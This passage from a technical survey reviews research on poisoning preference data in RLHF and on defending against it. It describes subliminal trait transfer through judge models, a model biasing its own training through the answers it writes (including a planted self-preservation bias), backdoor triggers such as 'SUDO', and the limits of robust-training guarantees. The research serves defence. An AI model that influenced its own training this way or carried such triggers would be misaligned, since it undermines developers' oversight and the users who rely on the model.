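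*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) studied the question in reinforcement learning, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the others. The models being trained, or students, were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and each judge was a copy of the student's starting model that favoured one animal. Students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to it. Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge favoured a different animal, to separate the effect of the judge's preference from other changes in training.

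Of 48 planned designs, 46 passed a check on the students' starting lists, and 17 of those showed a statistically established shift towards the judge's animal. The typical shift was small, changing the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7% between paired runs. Kim and Choi tested twelve designs for a change in the animals that students actually named. Only two showed one, and neither result held up after correction for the number of tests.

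The difference between the two judges carried the trait, though it made up only 0.4% to 4% of their total effect on the scores. When Kim and Choi removed this difference from the reward in two designs, the trait no longer transferred, although the students otherwise changed as much as before. Checking the judge's average behaviour would therefore reveal little.

They also tried judges that liked rude or harsh answers. These shifted the Qwen student's implied choices by at most one percentage point, and in two of the twelve designs the student's preference moved away from the judge's. They detected no transfer from judges of the other model family, or from 8-billion-parameter judges of either family. Developers who use a copy of a model to judge it seem the most exposed, but the measured effects are too small to compare with the backdoors in earlier sections.

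### Honest labels on biased answers

Replacing the judge or adding honest raters does not help if the bias comes from the answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how a model can influence its own training this way, because raters compare answers that the model wrote. If its better answers also tend to promote a brand, honest raters will choose them for their quality, and the label won't record why.

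A small example shows why a reward model can't separate the two. Suppose that an answer's score is

$$r = a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{bias},$$

and that in every comparison the chosen answer is one point better and also contains the bias, while the rejected answer does not. Its lead is then $a+b$. The weights $a=2$, $b=0$ fit the labels exactly as well as $a=1$, $b=1$. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, because every comparison pulls on both in the same way. The finished reward model pays for the bias even though every label is right.

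Hahm and colleagues built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it so that, when a prompt contained a common phrase, it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" repeatedly or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer (chosen) with the worst (rejected). In 41% of the pairs only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. GPT-4.1 was not favoring the word itself, since it picked the answer without "AI" in 79% of cases when two answers had similar content.

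Human raters behaved much the same. The researchers recruited 20 people on Prolific, a crowdworking site, and had each judge answers to 50 prompts. In 36% of cases, the answer they picked as best mentioned AI and the one they picked as worst did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases.

Training then amplified the bias. The model mentioned AI in 19% of its answers before training and in all of them after PPO or DPO. PPO was only weakly constrained, because Hahm and colleagues set the penalty strength $\beta$ to 0.001. Best-of-N, used here without training on the selected answers, raised the share from 20% with one answer to 60% with 16. It also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a wish for self-preservation.

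Using a reward model without the bias did not prevent this. Hahm and colleagues tried four from other developers, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. These models still picked the biased answers more often as N grew, because those answers were better. Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, best-of-N with 16 answers raised their share from 11% to 33%. The share did not rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

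Counting malicious raters would not reveal this problem. The malicious share is zero, and so is the poisoning rate, because nobody altered a record. Removing suspicious raters or taking majority votes would change little, because most honest raters prefer the better answer. Comparisons that break the link between the bias and answer quality would help, such as pairs of equally good answers of which only one contains the bias.

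The threat is smaller for a model that doesn't already link the bias with quality. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models with PPO, using reward models built on the biased comparisons, and the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21% for Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. When they mixed biased pairs into ordinary data, best-of-N amplified the bias when those pairs made up 5% of the comparisons.

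Hahm and colleagues planted the link deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. An attacker could try to create it without acting as a rater, by poisoning the examples a model imitates before preference learning. Repeating the whole process with fresh comparisons slowed the amplification by the fifth round, but the model's answers also improved more slowly. Two of three reward models designed to resist misleading features showed a similar trade-off, and with the third, the bias reached 100%.

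## What can be guaranteed when a fraction of the comparisons is corrupted?

An experiment can show that a defence stopped one attack, but a cleverer attack might still succeed. A guarantee is a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. The proof must specify what the attacker may do, how to measure the damage, and what kind of model the developer trains.

### The corruption model

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024, last revised July 2026) defines an attacker for a fixed dataset of $N$ comparisons. The adversary inspects the whole honest dataset and then alters up to $\varepsilon N$ records in any way, by flipping the label, replacing the answers, or both, where $\varepsilon$ is the corruption fraction. This definition covers attackers far better informed than any hired rater.

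They measure damage by the suboptimality gap, which is how far the trained model's average true reward falls below a target model's. True reward means the scores that honest raters' choices reflect.

No method can bring this gap to zero for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Suppose 52% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B and $\varepsilon$ is 4%. An adversary who flips 4% of the labels turns the split into 48–52. The developer would see the same data if honest raters really split 48–52 and there were no adversary. Whichever answer a method favours, that answer is worse in one of these two cases, and the loss is log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 points. The same argument gives 0.02 points when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The best possible guarantee is therefore a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$, however many comparisons the method uses.

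### Refitting on the records that fit best

The method of Mandal and colleagues has three steps. It applies to tasks with $H$ decisions in a row, such as a robot's movements. A single answer to a prompt is the case $H=1$. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features.

The first step is trimmed maximum likelihood. Ordinary training chooses the weights $\theta$ that make all the recorded labels as probable as possible. The trimmed version chooses the weights together with a subset $S$ of the records:

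$$\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 4%, the fit may ignore the 4% of records that match it worst. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the algorithm ranks the records by how probable the current weights make their labels, keeps the top 96%, refits the weights to those, and repeats until the fit improves by less than $\varepsilon^2$. This finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one. Because the adversary may also have altered the answers, the algorithm first rescales the features and filters out extreme ones.

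As an example of trimming, suppose that honest raters split 60–40 on one pair with 100 labels, an adversary flips four of the labels, and the developer trims four.

| Situation | Labels used in the fit | A's fitted lead |
|---|---|---|
| Honest labels, no trimming | 60–40 | 0.41 |
| Four flips, no trimming | 56–44 | 0.24 |
| Four flips, four records trimmed | 56–40 | 0.34 |
| No attack, four records trimmed | 60–36 | 0.51 |

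Trimming undoes more than half of the damage. But it can't distinguish malicious votes from honest minority votes, so it exaggerates the majority's preference when there is no attack.

### A cautious policy over a set of rewards

If the honest comparisons vary enough in every direction of the feature space, the trimmed weights end up close to the true ones and the developer can train on them directly. Otherwise Mandal and colleagues add a second step and keep a whole set of plausible reward models, known as a confidence set. It contains every model whose average log-likelihood falls short of the trimmed estimate's by at most

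$$6\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

The third step trains a policy (a rule for choosing answers) to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward model in the set. Comparisons provide information only about differences between scores, so the algorithm measures rewards relative to a reference policy. If answer A scores 0.1 to 0.5 points above the reference across the set, while answer C scores between 0.3 points below and 2 points above, the policy chooses A because its worst case is better.

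The set can be too large to be useful. With $H=1$, 100 features and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the first term is 0.6. A reward model that gives every answer the same score assigns each label a probability of 50%, which is an average loss (negative log-likelihood) of 0.69. This model therefore belongs to the set unless the trimmed estimate has an average loss below about 0.09, which requires giving the recorded labels a probability of about 91% on average. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with only 73% of held-out labels. In a case like theirs, the set would include the model in which no answer is better than any other, so the cautious policy would have no guaranteed improvement on the reference.

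### Three bounds and the data they need

Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on the gap, under different assumptions about how well the honest data cover the feature space.

The strongest bound is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$, the corrupted fraction. It requires uniform coverage, meaning that the two answers in a comparison must differ by at least a fixed amount, $\xi$, in every direction of the feature space. The proof also requires $\xi\ge 5\varepsilon$. If the features have length at most 1, $\xi$ can't exceed $4/d$, because the variation is spread over the feature space's $d$ directions. With 100 features, the bound therefore applies only when $\varepsilon$ is 0.8% or less.

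The second bound requires a low relative condition number, which means that the comparisons need to vary only in the directions in which the target policy's answers differ from those in the data. Under this weaker condition, the bound scales as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The loss of precision comes from how the algorithm searches the confidence set. It uses an existing method for learning from corrupted data, which returns only the value of the best policy, with an error of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. To find which way to move the weights, the algorithm shifts them slightly at random and divides the change in value by the size of the shift. Dividing by a small number magnifies the error, and even the best shift size leaves an error of about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

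For the third bound, Mandal and colleagues built a new subroutine that returns the direction itself, which improves the scaling to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This result also requires a bounded generalized coverage ratio, which means the average features of the target policy's answers must lie in directions that the data cover well.

| Coverage | Scaling | Gap after cutting $\varepsilon$ from 4% to 1% | Comparisons needed with $H=1$, $d=100$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ |
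|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nearly $\varepsilon$ | About a third | At least $10^6$ |
| Low relative condition number | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 71% | $10^{16}$ |
| Also a bounded coverage ratio | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Half | $10^{12}$ |

The last column omits constants. The first row shows a third rather than a quarter because the bound contains a factor that grows slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls. Under the second bound, a developer who cut the corrupted share from 4% to 1% by screening raters would lower the guaranteed loss by only 29%.

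The bounds are also large in absolute terms. The third is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon\,H^2d^{3/2}$. With $H=1$, $d=100$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and every other constant set to 1, it equals $0.1\times 1{,}000=100$. Rewards in this setting lie between $-\sqrt d=-10$ and $\sqrt d=10$, so the worst policy trails the best by at most 20 points, and a bound of 100 excludes no outcome. The bound would exclude some outcomes only if $\varepsilon$ were below 0.04%. Under the Bradley–Terry model one of the constants is at least 4, which lowers this threshold to 0.0025% or less.

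The actual loss could be much smaller than these upper limits. The limits show how damage grows with $\varepsilon$, but they don't give a percentage that a developer could treat as safe. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, a simple artificial environment, and left language models to future work.

### Bad labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every record but let the model explain some labels away. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own offset $\delta_i\ge 0$ and adds it to the lead of the chosen answer:

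$$P(\text{label}_i)=\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}+\delta_i).$$

An honest label needs no offset. If a malicious rater marked a clearly worse answer as better, a large offset can account for the label without any change in the scores. To stop the fit from excusing every label in this way, training adds a penalty of $\lambda\delta_i$ to the loss. The best offset is then

$$\delta_i=\max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac1\lambda-1\right)-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}),\;0\right\}.$$

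This formula caps the influence of any single comparison, because under R3M no correction can exceed $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.3$, the flipped label in the earlier example would outweigh 2.5 honest ones instead of about seven.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the fitted leads is at most

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C_0m}{n}\right),$$

where $s$ of the $n$ labels are bad, $m$ is the number of possible prompt–answer combinations, $C_0$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is at most 1/4. The second term also appears when all the labels are honest and vanishes as data accumulate. The first vanishes only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If it grows like the square root of $n$, for example, the data may contain 100 bad labels in 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. The tolerated share tends to zero.

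Any method, including R3M, needs that condition to recover the true rewards exactly, since the 52–48 example shows that exact recovery is impossible when a fixed share of labels is corrupt. If 1% of labels are corrupt, the first term is at least 2.56, which allows a typical error of 1.6 points. That is nearly as large as the reward gap between two answers when honest raters split 84–16.

The theorem also doesn't show that the offsets help. It averages the loss over all $n$ comparisons and sets $\lambda=1/n$. With this $\lambda$, raising an offset always increases the penalty more than it reduces the average loss, so the best offsets are all zero. The method is then an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with a limit on the size of the scores. The evidence for the offsets comes from experiments, which used a smaller $\lambda$.

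In simulated robot control, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward, which resembles a deliberate attack. The table shows the results for one robot, HalfCheetah, as a share of the return of a robot trained on the true reward.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

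R3M helped a little at the higher rates, but both methods collapsed when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

They also combined R3M with DPO on Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's dialogue data and human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They added no bad labels in the main test. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue, R3M won 64.1% of these comparisons and plain DPO won 59.9%. On summaries, R3M won 62.1% and DPO won 57.7%. R3M assigned a positive offset to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. These shares don't estimate how many raters were malicious, because an offset marks any label that disagrees with the fitted scores, and the number of offsets depends on $\lambda$. In a further test they flipped labels at random, and R3M again did better than DPO.

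### Flips during live training

When a chatbot learns from its users' votes, its training data isn't fixed, because earlier votes affect which answers it shows next. Di, He and Gu (2024) analyse this situation in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner receives a prompt in each of $T$ rounds, chooses two answers and observes which one wins. The adversary sees both answers and the honest label before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip at most $C$ labels. Regret measures the damage by adding up, over all rounds, how far the two chosen answers fall short of the best one.

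Their algorithm gives each vote a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is lower when earlier votes provide little information about the feature difference between the two answers, because a single flipped vote would then move the estimate the most. In the herbal supplement example, the paid rater's first votes would therefore have little effect. The protection fades, however, because the algorithm includes malicious votes when it calculates how much information it has.

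The regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\kappa},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. Regret thus grows in proportion to the number of flips. Di and colleagues also prove that, for some problems of this kind, no algorithm can do better than this order. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per round. Its first part, $d/(\kappa\sqrt T)$, disappears with time, but its second part is $d/\kappa$ times the flipped share and never does.

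This bound, too, is weak at realistic sizes. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, $1/\kappa$ is about 9.5 under the Bradley–Terry model. With 100 features and 1% of votes flipped, the part of the bound that doesn't shrink with more rounds is 9.5 points per round, but the two answers in a round can fall short by at most 4 points in total. If rewards lie between −3 and 3, $1/\kappa$ rises to about 400. A refined version of the algorithm for the Bradley–Terry curve removes $\kappa$ from the part that depends on $T$, but not from the part that depends on $C$. Di and colleagues explain that an adversary who sees the answers can save the flips for rounds with a clear winner, where the slope is smallest.

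The algorithm also needs a tolerance threshold $\bar C$, a guess at the number of flips. If there are fewer flips than $\bar C$, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. If there are more, the analysis guarantees only that regret grows no faster than $T$, which is always true. Di and colleagues note that regret stays of the same order as without an attacker even with about $\sqrt T$ flips. That is about 1,000 flips in a million votes, or 0.1%, and about 10,000 in 100 million, or 0.01%. As in the R3M example, the tolerated share shrinks as the data grow. An earlier result they cite shows that no method can do nearly as well as possible on clean data and also tolerate many more flips than this. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

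### Removing the comparisons that matter most

Trim-K Robust-DPO is the trimming defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It uses the score introduced earlier, the size of the gradient shift that flipping a label would cause in a log-linear model. The developer assumes that the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels, removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without trying to work out which labels are false. A softer version keeps the high-scoring comparisons but gives them less weight.

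Let $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_N$ be the scores in order. The theorem limits how far the gradient under attack can differ from the gradient of clean DPO on the full dataset. For any set of up to $K$ flips, the difference is at most

$$\frac{K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j\le K}s_j}{N}+\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}.$$

The first part accounts for removing records that may be clean. The second accounts for flips that survive the trimming, each of which can shift the gradient sum by at most $s_{K+1}$.

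Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and allows for 5% of the labels being flipped, so $K=5{,}000$. The 5,000 highest scores average 1.6 and the next one is 1.4. Trimming then contributes at most $(7{,}000+8{,}000)/100{,}000=0.15$, and the flipped labels that remain add at most $7{,}000/95{,}000=0.07$, for a total of about 0.22.

Without any defence, 5,000 flips could shift the gradient by at most $8{,}000/100{,}000=0.08$. The guarantee for the trimmed data is almost three times as large. The formula always gives a larger bound than the undefended limit, $\sum_{j\le K}s_j/N$, because it adds two positive terms to that limit. Trimming may still help in practice, because the error it adds can be much smaller than 0.15, but the formula can't show this. The paper states that its theorem doesn't rank defences.

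The theorem bounds the change in the trained weights by this figure divided by the curvature of the loss, and the curvature is small when there are many features. With 384 features, as in the paper's experiments, the curvature in this example is at most 0.0013, so the bound is at least 175. In the experiments, the most damaging attack flipped 30% of the labels and moved the weights of an undefended model by 31.

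These experiments used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences. A small text-embedding model supplied fixed features, and DPO trained only the weights on them. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the comparisons with the highest scores, and with an algorithm from Yang and colleagues that steers the model towards a chosen target. They describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

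They also tested a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point, and four earlier methods, two of which appear in the table below. NR-DPO, from 2024, corrects for random flips at a known rate. WDPO, from 2025, guards against a change in the population of raters. The table shows each trained model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a cleanly trained one, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where lower is better.

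| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| NR-DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against highest-score flips, but in that test the attacker flipped exactly the records that the defender removed. Against the targeted attack, only 42% of the flips fell among the trimmed records, and trimming alone left the model further from the clean one than no defence did. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement against this attack, and adding trimming lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. NR-DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, which supports the earlier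 warning that success against random errors is weak evidence of success against deliberate ones.

The defences also reduce performance when nobody attacks. In the "no attack" column, the developer correctly assumes that $K$ is zero. A developer who removed 30% of a clean dataset would end up at 0.018, and one who used the softer version would end up at 0.007. The penalty alone lost 0.069 on clean data, which is more than an undefended model lost when 30% of the labels were flipped at random.

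Smaller attacks make the trade-off worse. The researchers repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. They measured divergence over only two answers per prompt, so the numbers below aren't comparable with those above.

| Labels flipped | DPO, range over three datasets | Trim-K with penalty, same range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.010–0.015 | 0.024–0.039 |
| 10% | 0.024–0.035 | 0.027–0.048 |
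| 20% | 0.049–0.083 | 0.029–0.066 |
| 30% | 0.071–0.120 | 0.030–0.071 |

With 5% of comparisons corrupted, a rate that Rando and Tramèr already thought impractical for an attacker, the defence did more harm than the attack. The defence was clearly worthwhile only at 20% and above. The attack was also weaker at low rates because it had too few flips to reach its target.

### Limits that the guarantees share

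Each guarantee depends on a number the developer must supply: $\varepsilon$ for trimmed likelihood, $\bar C$ for the bandit algorithm and $K$ for Trim-K. If the number is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the defence discards or discounts honest data. The developer can't determine the right number from the data, since a 48–52 split looks the same whether nobody tampered with it or an adversary flipped 4% of the labels. The Trim-K experiments selected $K$ by comparing each result with a cleanly trained model, which a developer under attack would not have. Even then, with 20% of labels flipped, only 15 of the 36 selected values were at least 20%.

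The proofs also cover only models that are linear in fixed features, or tables of scores. Developers usually train all the layers of a neural network, which changes the features. Mandal and colleagues' method for searching the confidence set relies on the linear structure and would need new proofs for other reward models. Trim-K's ranking is only approximate once the features change. Wu and colleagues' attacks corrupted the small neural network more easily than the linear model, which gives some reason to doubt that linear guarantees carry over.

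A third limit, which matters most for backdoors, is that the suboptimality gap is an average over prompts. A guarantee that the model loses at most 0.1 points on average would allow it to lose 10 points on 1% of prompts, and a secret trigger may appear in far fewer than that. The coverage conditions don't help, because honest comparisons never contain the trigger. The conditions can hold only if the developer's definition of average quality leaves out prompts with the trigger, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to those prompts.

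Discarding the comparisons that the reward model fits worst would probably not remove such a trigger either, because a model that has learned the trigger fits the poisoned comparisons almost as well as the honest ones. Rando and Tramèr's reward model, trained on data that was 5% poisoned, agreed with about 74% of honest labels on ordinary prompts and ranked the answers as the attacker wanted on about 72% of prompts with "SUDO".

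## What does it help to know who gave each rating?

The methods in the previous section treat each comparison as a separate record. But a malicious rater supplies many comparisons, and a developer who records who rated what can act on them together. In the herbal supplement example, the paid rater supplied 600 of the 20,000 comparisons. A limit of 200 comparisons per rater would cut that rater's share to about 1% of the data, provided that the rater can't open a second account. The limit wouldn't help with replies about the supplement, because nobody else rated them. To check those ratings, the developer has to send the same comparisons to other raters and see whether they agree.

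Knowing who gave each rating helps even when every rater is honest. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that without this information no algorithm can always recover the average of the raters' scores, even with two raters, two answers and unlimited votes. For example, if 75% of anonymous votes favour answer A over answer B, both raters might choose A 75% of the time, which gives A an average lead of 1.10 points. But one rater might instead choose A 99.99% of the time and the other 50.01%, which gives A an average lead of 4.6 points. The anonymous votes look the same in both cases, but a developer who knows who cast each vote can estimate each rater's scores separately.

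### Three raters and a majority vote

The simplest use of identities is to send each comparison to three different raters, picked at random, and keep the majority's choice. Suppose that a share $m$ of raters is malicious, that they all vote for the same wrong answer, and that honest raters never err. The label is then wrong only if at least two of the three raters are malicious, which happens with probability

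$$3m^2(1-m)+m^3.$$

For a malicious share of 5% this is about 0.7%, and for 10% it is about 2.8%.

Honest raters make mistakes, which weakens the protection considerably. If each honest rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, the majority of three honest raters is wrong on about 7% of comparisons. If one of the three is malicious, the majority is right only when both honest raters are right, which happens 71% of the time, so the error rises to 29%.

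| Malicious share | Wrong labels if honest raters never err: one rater | Same: majority of three | Wrong labels if honest raters are right 84% of the time: one rater | Same: majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 7% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 24% | 15% |

In the last two columns, most of the benefit of voting comes from correcting honest mistakes. A malicious share of 5% adds 4.2 percentage points to the error with one rater and 3.7 points with three. With three raters, the same budget also covers a third as many comparisons.

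The calculation assumes that the developer assigns raters at random. Colluding raters who can choose their own tasks could rate the same comparison, and a chatbot user who votes on an answer to their own prompt is usually its only rater. Where random assignment is possible, it is most useful against backdoors. If 5% of raters are malicious, a second rater picked at random would still mislabel 5% of the comparisons that contain a trigger, as calculated in an earlier section. With three raters picked at random, malicious raters would be the majority on only 0.7% of those comparisons.

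### The limit at half

Suppose 50 raters always prefer the cautious reply about the supplement and 50 always prefer the flattering one. One group is honest and the other is working for the manufacturer. If the groups swapped roles, the votes would be the same, so an algorithm that uses only the votes can't do better than guess which group is honest, even with more votes from the same 100 people.

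The problem gets worse when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that the others can then copy the reliable raters' behaviour with the items shuffled. The data then contain several equally coherent groups of raters, and the honest group can't be identified from the votes alone.

The limit at half is consistent with the earlier result that a malicious share of about 9% is enough to reverse a pair on which honest raters split 55–45. That result concerned a single pair, and a developer can learn almost nothing about a rater from one vote. The limit at half applies to what a developer can learn from each rater's whole record. A developer can't distinguish a malicious rater from an honest one by a single vote for the flattering reply on a contested pair, but can notice someone who votes that way on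 200 pairs in a row.

### How trusted comparisons break the tie

A developer can find out which camp is honest by using a small set of trusted comparisons, which are known to be honest. If the two camps disagree everywhere, one trusted comparison is enough. If they disagree on only 1% of comparisons, there is a 37% chance that 100 trusted ones picked at random will include none of the disputed ones. The developer would do better to find the comparisons on which the camps disagree and check some of those.

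Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a few outside judgements can make up for an unreliable majority. In their setting, workers rate the quality of items on a scale from 0 to 1, and a manager wants to find the best items, for example the top half. A share $\alpha$ of the workers is reliable. The rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable workers behave. After the workers have finished, the manager rates a small random sample of the items.

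The method assumes that reliable workers roughly agree with one another and so form one large group. If reliable workers make up at least 20% of the total, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager compares each group with their own ratings and keeps the group that matches best. Each worker rates only a few items, and two workers seldom rate the same one, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings. It does this under a constraint that favours tables with only a few distinct kinds of rater. It also limits how many items each worker can place at the top, because otherwise a spammer who praised half of all items would outweigh honest workers who praised a tenth.

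The guarantee is that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most a tolerance $t$ worse than the best possible selection. If the manager wants the top fraction $\beta$, the number of ratings required is of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,t^4}\ \text{per worker}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta t)}{\beta\,t^2}\ \text{for the manager.}$$

The number of ratings needed from the manager and from each worker doesn't grow with the number of workers, as long as there are about as many items as workers. To find the top half of the items with a tolerance of 0.1 when 40% of workers are reliable, the manager needs to give about 800 ratings and each worker about 310,000, ignoring constant factors. If 80% of workers are reliable, each worker needs to give about 39,000. The manager's share is feasible, but the workers' share is far more than a contractor could do. Steinhardt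 and colleagues think their requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary and their requirement for the manager is close to the minimum.

The guarantee also requires that the manager assign items at random, that the reliable workers make independent errors, and that they share the manager's view of which items are substantially better. The tolerance, like the suboptimality gap, is an average, so a narrow attack can stay within it. A worker who rates honestly on 99% of items and lies about one product would fit in with the reliable group, and a random sample of 800 items might include hardly any about that product. A developer could add trusted comparisons on subjects that someone might want to distort, but not on a trigger the developer doesn't know about.

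### Ranking items when some voters are malicious

The clearest results on what share of malicious raters can be tolerated come from rank aggregation, which combines votes on pairs of items into one ranking of a fixed list. Researchers in this field call voters "Byzantine" if they can vote in any way and coordinate with each other.

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the developer doesn't know who gave each rating. The developer sees only the share of votes each item won in each pair, and the adversary can replace that share for some pairs. The adversary does best by picking a group of items and altering only their results against items outside the group. If all of these results shift by the same factor, the data fit a different set of Bradley–Terry scores perfectly and show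 no sign of tampering. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given unlimited honest votes, the true scores can be recovered if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, honest pairs outnumber corrupted pairs between the groups.

If the compared pairs are chosen at random, this condition becomes a limit on corruption: the adversary must not corrupt more than a quarter of any item's pairs. The limit is a quarter because, when the adversary splits the items into equal halves, about half of each item's pairs cross the split, and corrupting half of those is enough.

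Agarwal and colleagues' efficient algorithm has a much lower proven tolerance. It looks for contradictions among three or more items. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C by four to one, so an even result between A and C shows that at least one of the three results is wrong. The proof covers corruption of at most 0.8% of each item's pairs, even if the data include every possible pair, though the algorithm withstood higher rates in experiments. They also found that two real datasets were so thinly connected that corrupting a single pair could make the true scores unrecoverable.

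Counting corrupted pairs is a poor way to measure an attack by malicious raters, because a few of them can affect most pairs. If 5% of voters are malicious and 20 voters judge each pair, 64% of pairs include at least one malicious vote. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) presents a method that uses a record of who cast each vote, and proves that it can tolerate any share of malicious voters strictly below half. The paper also proves that no algorithm can succeed reliably at half or above, using the same argument about camps that swap roles.

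Their method asks a random group of voters to compare one item with every item it is paired with. It then adds up each voter's choices in many combinations and compares the totals with the median voter's. The median is a safe reference point because honest voters are the majority. Honest totals vary by chance within a known range, so a voter who systematically favours the item falls far outside it. If more voters fall that far out than chance would explain, the method removes them. The filter leaves in voters whose dishonesty makes little difference to the totals, so someone who lies about one pair and answers honestly on the rest will pass.

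The price is a large number of votes on each pair, at least

$$\frac{18\,d}{(1-2m)^2},$$

where $d$ is the largest number of other items that any item is paired with and $m$ is the malicious share. With $d=20$, this is about 560 votes per pair for a malicious share of 10% and 9,000 for 40%. The error bound is also very loose. Datar and colleagues calculate that, with the thresholds from their proof, the faster version of the filter would do nothing unless there were more than $10^{21}$ items.

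They therefore used adjusted thresholds in their experiments, which had 200 items and 100 votes per pair. Rank Centrality, a standard method, produced a ranking almost uncorrelated with the true one when about 30% of voters always chose the weaker item. The filter did better under all four voting strategies they tested. It roughly halved the error in the scores under the most damaging strategy, in which malicious voters all followed the same arbitrary order.

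Unlike in these experiments, most prompts in a preference dataset appear only once or a few times, and most comparisons have one label, so a developer can't take the median of hundreds of votes on a pair. They could compare raters through a shared reward model instead, but the proofs don't cover that.

### Raters who lie to get their way

The attackers above want to distort the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who misreport their real preferences to get a trained model that suits them better. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting.

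A small example based on theirs shows why ordinary methods fail the test. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about brevity. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, while reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity. A developer who adds up the two raters' rewards chooses A, 1 to 0.75. If rater 1 pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer chooses B. Rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

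Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. Strategyproof methods, under which no rater gains by misreporting their preferences, can also perform badly. With $k$ raters, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case, which is 1% for 100 raters. The proof uses a classic result in voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

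They propose a compromise, the pessimistic median. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each rater's comparisons, and work out a range of plausible values around them.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights instead of the mean.
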